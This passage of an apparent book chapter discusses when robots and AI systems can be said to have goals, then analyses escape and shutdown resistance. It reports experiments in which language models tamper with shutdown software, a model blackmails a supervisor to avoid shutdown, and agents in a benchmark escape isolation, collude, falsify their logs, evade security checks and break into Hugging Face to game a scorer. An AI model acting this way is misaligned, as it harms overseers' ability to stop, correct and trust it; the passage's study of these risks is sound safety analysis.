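Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, which allows talk of a goal only when the goal groups together episodes that otherwise have little in common. He describes an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of input always produces one kind of movement, so a goal would explain nothing more. The rule does allow talk of a goal when an animal gets food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells, because its movements have in common only that they tend to bring food. An observer can then predict that "It will go after that rabbit somehow" without knowing how.

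Dennett and Bennett disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs. Dennett would grant it a handful in a very thin sense, though he notes that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If somebody let it see when people were shivering and buy its own fuel, its states would become more specifically about heat, but Dennett sees no exact point at which they would turn into real beliefs. Bennett agrees that this is a matter of degree but thinks a plain thermostat has no beliefs at all. His stricter view is safer for judging robots, because a robot that turns left at every yellow sign shouldn't count as having a goal of turning left.

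### Comparing a goal with a fixed reaction

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the question into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, such as turning right when there is a wall ahead. An agent chooses whatever action best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each description assigns a probability to the movements that an observer saw. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

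P(agent | movements) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of those movements averaged over the possible goals, and D is their probability averaged over the possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any one of the balloons, while a device reacted only to what was directly ahead and to its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. They also strongly favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid them. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. They favoured an agent even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach.

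Whether a robot appears to have a goal depends on which descriptions are compared. On one path, the triangle switched balloons partway. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this worse than describing it as a device, but describing it as an agent that could switch goals explained it far better. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, both the agent and device descriptions fitted badly, but the calculation still gave a 92 per cent probability of a device because it included no other option, such as a loose cable in the case of a real robot.

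Suppose the box robot makes ten turns on its way to the charger, choosing between two options each time, and every turn is correct. If an agent seeking the charger would turn correctly 90 per cent of the time, the probability of ten correct turns is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a device that turns at random, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the result favours the agent by about 360 to 1. But a device that reproduces the demonstrated route with 90 per cent reliability also has a probability of 0.35, so the ten turns don't distinguish it from the agent. Staff would have to block the route to tell the two apart. If the agent would then turn into the office with a probability of 0.9 and the route-follower with a probability of 0.05, seeing that turn would shift the odds towards the agent by a factor of 18.

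### Looking for the goal inside

Some people hold that a belief or desire must be a particular physical state inside its owner. Dennett says that on this view, having a belief is like having a virus, a fact about the body that outsiders can only infer from symptoms. In one popular version, the brain contains something like sentences, and the physical processes that operate on them produce behaviour. Dennett expects some version of this to prove correct, but he would count it as a discovery about how brains work. In his view, people first find that they can predict something's behaviour by treating it as having goals, and then try to interpret its internal states as representations.

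Such states are easier to investigate in robots because engineers can read and change their software. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning programs that guide their actions by generating explicit targets, or situations to bring about. Most of these programs accepted impossible targets they had generated, and they often acted erratically while pursuing them. A program like this has an internal goal even when its movement looks aimless to an observer.

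A convincing test would change only the robot's internal state, then check whether the robot pursues the new goal and achieves it. Chen and colleagues partly met this standard when they swapped π0.5's internal numbers, because the swap often redirected the arm but never got it to complete the other task.

### Four tests of behaviour

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a manufacturer's network, so they usually have to rely on what the robot does. The accounts above suggest four tests.

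A robot with a goal should reach the same end by different routes. If it always makes the same movements, describing those movements is enough, and Bennett's condition isn't met.

A robot with a goal should also persist past obstacles, in a way that suits the obstacle. Reaching the target isn't enough to show this, because a robot can get there by luck. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models steer a small wheeled robot at the company Andon Labs. One task was to reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres, which meant planning a route around a corner. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five attempts, but the paper attributes this to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls, and repeated failed moves let the robot drift around the corner.

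A robot that has a goal should stop or start doing something else once it reaches that goal. If it walks over the charger and into the wall, charging probably wasn't its goal. If the goal is to keep something steady, such as a temperature, the robot should act when the value drifts and rest when it doesn't.

Finally, the robot should respond to information about its goal. If it sees somebody move the charger, it should go to the new place. False information should mislead it in a predictable way. Bennett's example is an animal that catches flies and sometimes takes in a piece of bark of the same size and shape.

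This table applies the tests to typical versions of three familiar machines.

| Machine | Different routes | Persistence | Stopping | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. It can only switch the heating on or off. | No. If the boiler is broken, it keeps sending the same signal. | Yes. It switches off at the set temperature. | Only from one thermometer. |
| Heat-seeking missile | Yes. Its path depends on where the target goes. | Partly. It follows a target that turns, but can't plan a way around a hill. | Not testable, because it explodes. | Yes. It tracks the heat source, and a flare can mislead it. |
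| Robot vacuum returning to its dock | Yes, if it keeps a map. | Usually. It drives around a chair. | Yes. It stays on the dock. | Partly. Many can search for a dock that somebody has moved. |

A vacuum that bounces off the furniture until it happens to detect the dock's signal would do worse, much like the triangle that followed walls.

A machine that passes these tests has a goal, but the goal is emergent only if it arose in training and nobody specified it. The missile does fairly well on the tests, but engineers specified what it should pursue. The corner-seeking mouse from the maze experiments is a better candidate for an emergent goal, because it passes the test of different routes and nobody intended it to seek the corner. But the corner is always in the same place, so the mouse's visits don't show whether it would respond to information about a new location.

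The box robot's single walk is not enough to decide any of the tests. Staff would have to start it from several places, put a pallet in its way and see what it does when it reaches the charger. They should also try it with a full battery. If its goal is to charge, it has no reason to go to the charger then, but if it has a habit of walking there after the last box, it would still go. Putting an empty charger casing across the hall would show whether the robot is drawn to the sight of a charger. Someone should stand by the power switch throughout, since the robot may do something new.

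### Goals that behaviour cannot separate

Even a long series of trials may leave two goals equally likely. Suppose that in every training situation, exactly the same actions are best for goal A and for goal B. A policy that is optimal for A is then also optimal for B. In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, the probability of an action depends on the goal only through which actions are best for it, so

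P(movements | A) = P(movements | B)

Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds between A and B by the ratio of these probabilities. The ratio is 1, so the odds never change, however many training situations someone watches. The same thing happened temporarily in the grid, where for about 16 steps one of the triangle's paths pointed away from one balloon but did not distinguish between the other three.

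For the box robot, goal A might be to put every box on the conveyor, and goal B to get every box off the pallet. While the conveyor runs, both goals require the same movements. If the conveyor jams, a robot with goal B might start stacking boxes on the floor.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about AI systems that answer questions. An honest system reports what it believes, while a dishonest one gives whatever answer its human evaluators would judge to be true. The two give the same answers as long as the evaluators are right. They prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce the dishonest one.

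If two possible goals would lead a robot to act differently in some situation outside training, investigators can test it in that situation or look for evidence in its network. If no possible evidence would distinguish the two goals, Dennett and Bennett agree that there is no hidden fact about which one the robot has.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Repeated trials also show whether a robot keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split the average error into two parts:

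error = bias² + variance

When a robot has to stop at a mark, its error is the average squared distance between where it stops and the mark. Bias is the distance from the mark to the robot's average stopping point, and variance measures how widely the stops scatter around that average. In this invented example, the mark is at 0 centimetres and each robot makes five attempts.

| Robot | Stops at (cm) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error |
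|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 29, 31, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 900 | 0.4 | 900.4 |
| Scattered | −40, 35, 10, −25, 20 | 0 | 0 | 790 | 790 |

Both robots typically miss by about the same distance, 30 centimetres for the steady one and 28 for the scattered one. Hägele and colleagues' main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0.04 per cent for the steady robot and 100 per cent for the scattered one. Five attempts are too few to show that the scattered robot has no bias, because the average of five such stops has a standard error of about 14 centimetres.

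Hägele and colleagues tested language models, not robots. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was also true of longer attempts compared with shorter ones at the same question, although accuracy was similar. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

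Another experiment trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they could pursue it steadily. Averaging several answers from a language model reduced its variance, but Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for actions in the world. A robot that drops a box of glasses can't undo the damage to try again and average the results.

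They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They based this on tasks with known right answers, where they believed training had aimed at the intended objective. Where the training objective is badly specified, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a robot that learned from demonstrations to walk to a charger.

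A consistent error doesn't prove that a robot has the wrong goal either. If a miscalibrated camera reports everything 30 centimetres too far to the right, a robot that aims perfectly at the mark will stop 30 centimetres to the right of it every time. In Dennett's terms, the robot has a false belief about where the mark is but the right desire. An engineer can check by comparing the camera's reading with a tape measure while the robot stands still. Moving the mark 50 centimetres to the right also helps. If the robot still stops where it did before, it is heading for a fixed place, which the camera error doesn't explain. If it again stops 30 centimetres to the right of the mark, it may well have a bad camera.

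Scattered errors don't rule out a goal either. A robot that heads for a box at −40 on some attempts and another at 35 on others may have a clear goal each time, even though its average position is close to the mark. The amount of scatter also depends on what somebody measures. If a robot reaches the charger by five different routes, its path varies a lot but its destination hardly varies, which is good evidence that it has a goal.

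### Seeing too much or too little

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised students of animal behaviour not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. Dennett has a similar rule, which Bennett endorses and summarises as "Don't inflate". In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues raise the same concern about research on AI scheming, which they compare with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. A viral video of a robot kicking somebody is also an anecdote, and usually comes without a theory of what the robot would do next.

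But sometimes the simpler explanation is the one that includes a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go is short to state and predicts a lot. A robot's policy is a similar list of numbers, so calling its behaviour "just a mechanism" may be true but gives no specific prediction of what the robot will do.

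Demanding certainty before saying that a robot has a goal is also risky. Behaviour can't provide certainty, so people would ignore real goals. How much evidence people need depends on what they intend to do. Suppose a day of tests on the box robot costs 1,000 dollars and would prevent 100,000 dollars of harm if the robot looks for ways around barriers. The tests are worth running if the probability that it has this goal is above 1 per cent. A company should have much better evidence before it announces that its robot has a goal.

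### What a robot's own words prove

Robots that run on language models can also produce text about themselves. During the early development of Butter-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the wheeled robot when its battery ran low and its charging dock malfunctioned. The model at first soberly reported a timeout and a battery at 19 per cent, and recommended that somebody check the dock. The same request to redock kept arriving, and after about twenty failures the model was writing that the system had achieved consciousness and chosen chaos. It then produced mock therapy notes and a musical about docking. Tom's Hardware's *Stressed-out LLM-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown* took the text at face value, saying that the model must have seen an existential crisis.

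Dennett considers what people freely say the best evidence of what they want, partly because people who declare a desire tend to act on it. The robot's text doesn't match its actions well. It announced a refusal by quoting the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but a later verse mentions 25 attempts to dock. Sharrock and colleagues report no chaotic act alongside the announcement. A model trained on large amounts of human writing can imitate stories about robots breaking down, and a long run of identical failures may have prompted it to do so. The attempts to dock don't show a desire to survive either, since docking was the assigned task.

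Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the monologue with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure but went no further. One transcript is also a small sample. Hägele and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time. An investigator who read only one answer could form almost any view of the model's attitude.

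Inspired by the monologue, Sharrock and colleagues tested whether a low battery could push models into undesirable actions. They led the models to believe that the charger was broken and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. Actions like these are better evidence than a monologue. But to show that the models acted to get the charger fixed, someone would have to make the same request when the battery is full and the charger works.

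A robot's words are most informative when they help to cause its movements. If the box robot's planner wrote "go to the door" and its movement policy received that line as an instruction, an engineer can delete the line, run the scene again and see whether the robot stays. The engineer could also ask the robot why it went, but its answer might not be honest. Friedl and colleagues proved that, for systems that answer questions, even perfect feedback on their answers in training does not guarantee honesty.

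## How deliberate escape differs from loss of control

The driver who thought the box robot wanted to get out was making a bigger claim than the supervisor who couldn't stop it. He was describing a deliberate escape, in which a system chooses an action because it frees the system from confinement, oversight or shutdown. A robot can end up in the car park without having chosen to escape.

### What has to be true of an escape

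The walk to the door is a deliberate escape only if the robot represents the yellow tape as a boundary, or represents that the supervisor is about to switch the robot off, and this representation influences what the robot does next. A camera image that contains the tape isn't enough, because the policy may treat the tape as part of the floor.

The robot must also be able to overcome the limit. It can step over tape, but it can do little about a steel door or a power switch in another room.

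Finally, the robot must act in order to remove the limit. If it was heading for the charger and the tape lay across its route, crossing the tape was a side effect. Staff could check by removing the tape. If the robot still walks the same route, it wasn't trying to get past the tape. A similar test could be used for the humanoid in Shaoxing that kicked the remote out of an engineer's hand. The engineer could repeat the routine holding a water bottle, and if the robot kicked that too, the kick would have had nothing to do with what the remote does.

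Escape doesn't require a wish for freedom. A robot that blocks its own shutdown so that it can finish a pallet is escaping from shutdown, even if stacking boxes is its only goal.

Escape often involves concealment, because anyone who notices can restore the limit. But a robot could also escape openly, for example by jamming a door open in full view of the staff. Nor does concealment prove that a robot is trying to escape. The simulated hand that learned to look as if it were grasping an object misled the people judging it, but it wasn't trying to remove any limit on itself.

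### Escape without loss of control, and the reverse

When the box robot walks off while the remote's battery is flat, people have lost control of it. The robot has not escaped, because it did nothing to the battery and may have no representation of the remote.

For the opposite case, suppose the robot's planner has read that the supervisor switches everything off at six, and the robot interferes with the remote to keep working. The technician presses the button on its back, and the robot sinks to the floor. The robot deliberately resisted one means of control, but people could still stop it, so they never lost control in the operator's sense. If the button had also depended on software that the robot could change, the same action would have caused a loss of control.

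Whether an escape attempt leads to a loss of control depends mostly on which controls the system cannot reach. This is a good reason to have an independent emergency stop, whatever one thinks about robots' goals.

### The body leaving and the software leaving

People use "escape" both for a robot that leaves a building and for software that leaves a robot, and these need very different things.

To leave a place, a robot needs a way out, enough battery and some means of moving. It doesn't need to know that anyone has confined it. For example, a robot vacuum that rolls through an open front door has left the house, whether or not it planned to.

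To escape, software needs a network connection, permission to send itself elsewhere or a way to do so without permission, another computer powerful enough to run it, and something on that computer to start it. A movement policy has none of these by itself, because it only outputs targets for joints, grippers and wheels. A language model that can run commands on a computer has at least some of them.

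Some robots have a planner that runs in a data centre and sends instructions over a network. Locking such a robot in a room confines its body but not the planner. Software can also act outside its confinement by sending commands to other people's computers, without copying itself anywhere.

### Four famous escapes

In June 2002 a small robot called Gaak got out of its pen at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, where it was part of a show about predator and prey robots. Staff had left it alone for about 15 minutes. It reached the car park, where a visitor nearly drove into it. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist behind the project, told reporters he was surprised it had found its way out. The accounts don't support the claim that Gaak was trying to leave, because a robot that keeps moving and turns away from obstacles will eventually find a gap, even if nothing in it represents the pen.

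The Russian company Promobot reported in June 2016 that one of its robots had rolled out of a test site in Perm after an engineer left a gate open. It said the robot held up traffic when its battery ran down and it stopped in the road. Pictures confirm that a robot stood in the road, but the rest comes from the company, which gained a lot of publicity, and many people suspected a stunt. Even if the company's account is true, it doesn't show that the robot was trying to escape.

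In a video that spread in November 2024, a small robot named Erbai enters a showroom in Shanghai at night, asks some larger robots whether they are working overtime, and leads them out. Erbai's maker, a company in Hangzhou, said it had arranged the visit as a test with the agreement of the larger robots' owner. It's less clear how much of the conversation staff wrote in advance, but the robots did not escape if their owner had agreed to let them leave.

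The fourth story involves no real robot. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator kept forbidding strikes, the drone killed the operator, and when it lost points for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

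Hamilton's drone is the only one of the four machines whose story clearly includes a motive for removing human control, and that story is fiction. The story still illustrates a serious argument about why a machine with a task might resist its operators.

### Why a robot with a task might resist shutdown

The argument is older than today's robots. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, traces it to Steve Omohundro, who warned in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. The robot would not need to fear anything, since it can't win a game while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the point, arguing that self-preservation helps with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Applied to a single robot, the argument needs these premises:

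1. The robot has a goal that it has not yet achieved.
2. It is less likely to achieve the goal if somebody switches it off.
3. It represents the possible shutdown and this consequence of it.
4. It has some action that makes shutdown less likely, and it can tell which action that is.
5. It chooses actions by comparing what they are likely to bring about.
6. The benefit of the action outweighs its costs, including costs to any other goals it has.

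If all six hold, the robot will tend to resist.

Shutting a robot down doesn't always make it fail at its goal. Clark argues that it does, by definition, when the goal requires the robot to keep operating for some time. It doesn't if the goal is an empty pallet and a second robot will finish the job. Clark also reports an objection by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who concluded that we shouldn't give an agent with randomly selected desires better than even odds of making choices that promote its own survival. Clark replies that having a goal that takes time to achieve is enough to give an agent a reason to survive. But he concedes that we can't predict what a machine will do if we know only the direction of an incentive and not its size.

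The size can be made explicit. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his model, as Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets it out, somebody will press the button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone and with a lower probability f if the agent interferes. Let U be how much the agent values what happens if it stays on, and P how much it values what happens if it is switched off. For an agent that maximises expected value, interfering at a cost c gains

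(g − f) × (U − P) − c

Suppose that the box robot values each box it moves at one point and has 40 boxes left. There is a 50 per cent chance that staff will switch it off before it moves any of them, and it could reduce that chance to 10 per cent by interfering. Interfering would raise its expected score by 0.4 × 40 = 16 points, before counting the time it takes. If it takes as long as moving five boxes, the net gain is 11 points. If U is lower than P, as it might be for a robot that expects to lose points for dropping boxes, the gain from interfering becomes a loss and the robot has a reason to get itself switched off.

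Thornley proves that if an agent meets a few conditions that look harmless, it will often interfere with the button, either to keep people from pressing it or to get them to press it, even at some cost to itself. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. If the box robot also counted interference as a loss of 20 points, its 11-point gain would become a 9-point loss, and it would leave the button alone.

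Thorstad thinks that arguments for shutdown resistance often neglect the possibility that an agent has many goals, including respect for what people want. Showing that survival helps with one goal doesn't show that it helps with all of them together. He describes his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk and dropping it when asked. The dog wants to eat it, but may also prefer to drop it when he asks. A robot could likewise want to finish the pallet but prefer to stop when someone asks it to.

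The argument also weakens if the robot isn't sure it is doing the right thing. Clark restricts the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see nothing to learn from being overruled. A robot that takes a press of the stop button as evidence that somebody may be standing behind it has a reason to stop, even in terms of its own task.

### How far a narrow policy meets the premises

The premise that shutdown would prevent success easily holds for a policy like the box robot's. It also holds for a conveyor belt, so it doesn't distinguish a machine that would resist shutdown from one that wouldn't.

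It's doubtful that such a policy has a goal at all, since the tests of robot arms mostly showed habits. It's even harder to see how the policy would represent a shutdown. If it learned from recordings of people moving boxes, each recording ended when the demonstration did, so the training data contained nothing about what happens to the remaining boxes once a robot is off. The policy may well respond to a person holding a remote, because the person appears in the camera image, but it can do that without representing what the remote can do.

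The robot is physically able to make shutdown less likely, for example by walking away from the supervisor. But a policy that turns images directly into movements doesn't compare possible outcomes before it acts. Reinforcement learning can train a policy to take some account of consequences, but with the discounting described earlier, finishing the pallet twenty minutes later would count for almost nothing.

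Reinforcement learning could still produce shutdown resistance without any of this reasoning. Suppose a simulated person sometimes walks up to the robot and ends the attempt. Versions of the policy that back away collect more reward, so training makes backing away more likely. On the warehouse floor, the robot would then retreat from anybody who came near it, including a technician reaching for its power button. This would be shutdown resistance because it delays shutdown, but it wouldn't be an escape because it is only a learned reaction to an approaching figure. It would still be dangerous, and developers could test for it by having somebody who can't switch the robot off walk up to it.

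A language model used as a planner comes much closer to meeting the premises. It was trained on a lot of text about machines and off switches. It can read a label on a button and infer that a switched-off robot won't finish its patrol, and its developers may have given it the ability to change files.

### A robot dog and a red button

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, reported a test of such a robot in February 2026. Its *Technical Report* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog, seeing through the dog's camera and sending it movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

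When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes interfered with the shutdown software. It resisted in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common, but the model still resisted in some simulated trials.

Ten trials are too few to tell whether the physical robot was really less resistant than the simulated one. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and the simulated rate falls inside that range. The physical trials do show that the behaviour can occur with a real machine, a real button and a person in the room.

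The dog meets most of the conditions for escape. The model could read what the button was for, see that it had been pressed, and access software that determined whether the shutdown would happen. It changed that software after the press, which suggests that it did so because of the shutdown. A comparison with the same button labelled "ROOM LIGHTS" would make this more certain.

The model could interfere with the shutdown in this demonstration because the button only sent a shutdown request to the robot's software, which gave the model a chance to act first. A switch that cut power to the motors would have stopped the dog whatever the model did to its files. The result of 52 in 100 therefore applies to a setup in which the model could tamper with its own off switch, and doesn't mean that people would lose control of half of all robots run by language models.

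### What clearer instructions changed

The dog experiment followed a larger set of tests without a robot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model had to solve maths problems, and partway through it was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

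According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown should take priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

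Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the background text in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. This is awkward for a robot maker, who might put standing safety rules there.

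Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the reason, using an earlier version of Palisade's test and mainly the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure, counting anything but immediate compliance with the shutdown as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first. By that measure, Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time at first and 84 per cent when the instructions told it to allow a shutdown. In the model's written reasoning, the researchers often found uncertainty about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority, and sometimes the suggestion that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

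They then rewrote the instructions to put the shutdown above every other instruction and to explain how to comply. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, and did so again when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials each. When the shutdown came only after the maths was finished, all three models complied every time, even with the original instructions.

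A small replication had a similar result. In a one-week project published on the blog of BlueDot, a provider of AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3 per cent. In a factory whose robots receive a thousand stop commands a day, a rate of 3 per cent would mean about 30 resisted commands a day, and 0.3 per cent about three.

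Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that they too thought the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But they disputed that clearer instructions fully solve the problem, because some models in their tests still resisted when told that shutdown took top priority. Part of the disagreement comes from how the instructions were worded, since in DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's own.

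Thorstad is more sceptical of the evidence as a whole. He points out that the Palisade study used a single task in which nobody could be harmed, that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and that the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from how models behave on maths problems. They are less reassuring about robots, because the dog resisted in a different task, and an operator in a hurry may not phrase an instruction as carefully as a researcher who has had many attempts.

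### Protecting a task or wanting to survive

A system that resists shutdown to finish a task, such as a patrol, and one with a general drive to survive can behave identically in one situation, but they should differ in others. The first has no reason to resist once the patrol is over. It should also accept being replaced by another robot that will complete the patrol, and it should switch itself off if that helps the task. The second should resist in all of these cases, unless something else outweighs its drive to survive.

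By this standard, DeepMind's results favour the explanation that the models were protecting a task rather than their own survival. The models complied with shutdown once they had finished the maths, and Gemini complied with clear instructions even when the shutdown meant it would be replaced. The results don't rule out a weak preference for survival that the models' readiness to follow instructions easily overrides.

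Other experiments are harder to classify. Thorstad recalls one in which Claude 4, given access to fictional emails, learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the models it tested no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would share their goals. Most still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

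The distinction affects how operators can prevent the behaviour. If a robot only protects its current task, they can give it a task that includes stopping on request, and the tests suggest that this often works. If it has a survival drive that doesn't depend on its task, no change to the task will help. But a robot without a survival drive isn't necessarily safe. In each new task, it could work out that being switched off would stop it from completing the task, and resist, so its operators would have to get the instructions right every time.

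### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The largest documented case of AI systems leaving their confinement involved software, not robots. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands on computers, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and several hundred broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

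The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's account from that month that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. In August, OpenAI followed this with a technical report, and investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a research group, reached a somewhat different conclusion about the motive after six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

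Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method because of a mistake in the benchmark, which affects an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs. About 1,200 agents used the unofficial message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark asked for, but held back because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly.

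That belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have passed simply by submitting their answers. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and attacked another company as part of that effort. By the test of false information, this is strong evidence that the agents had a goal, since their behaviour makes sense only given what they wrongly believed about the scorer.

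METR also used software to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully and considered the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI's earlier account therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

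Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. One agent asked for a volunteer who would accept "permadeath". Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours, then apparently decided to go ahead. The agents who recruited volunteers argued that an agent that had already spoiled its chance of passing had little left to lose. That argument makes sense if an agent cares about passing the test or helping its peers, but makes very little sense if it wants to keep running.

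The agents often tried to conceal what they did, mostly from the scorer. At least 20 per cent of those in the sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded, in small tests. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks at both companies. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and only weakly when they did, although a few gave innocent-sounding descriptions of harmful changes to Hugging Face's systems. Many recognised that the attack went beyond what their task allowed, but only a handful considered alerting a human, and none of those did.

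This meets the conditions given earlier for deliberate escape from confinement. The agents represented the limits on their task, had the means to get past them, and did so to reach something they wanted. The escape wasn't an attempt to avoid shutdown. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, some of the agents whose reasoning METR quotes decided to wait.

It is less clear that anybody lost control in the operator's sense. Hugging Face was able to cut the agents off, and OpenAI could presumably have ended their runs sooner if its staff had realised what was happening. Oversight failed first. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, a period that METR's investigation did not cover.

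The evidence about the agents' motives is unusually rich. METR had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators couldn't establish why, but the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read this reasoning, so it is probably more candid than their answers to questions would be. Nobody has comparable evidence for the humanoids in the viral videos, whose movement policies mostly don't produce written reasoning.

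The evidence also has weaknesses. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some contained entries that the agents had falsified. There was so much material that METR relied on AI agents to read it, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, an unreleased research system, because OpenAI had taken it out of use. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced agents that would attack another company to pass a test.

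## Early warning signs and how much they predict

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages on an unofficial board, where anyone who looked could have noticed them. A robot usually leaves fewer traces, and most of them are numbers in its records. The box robot's motors might have run warm for a week before its walk, or it might have stopped a little nearer to the tape each day. Staff need to know whether such a sign points to an overheating motor or an ignored instruction, because the two call for different responses.

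### What different signs warn of

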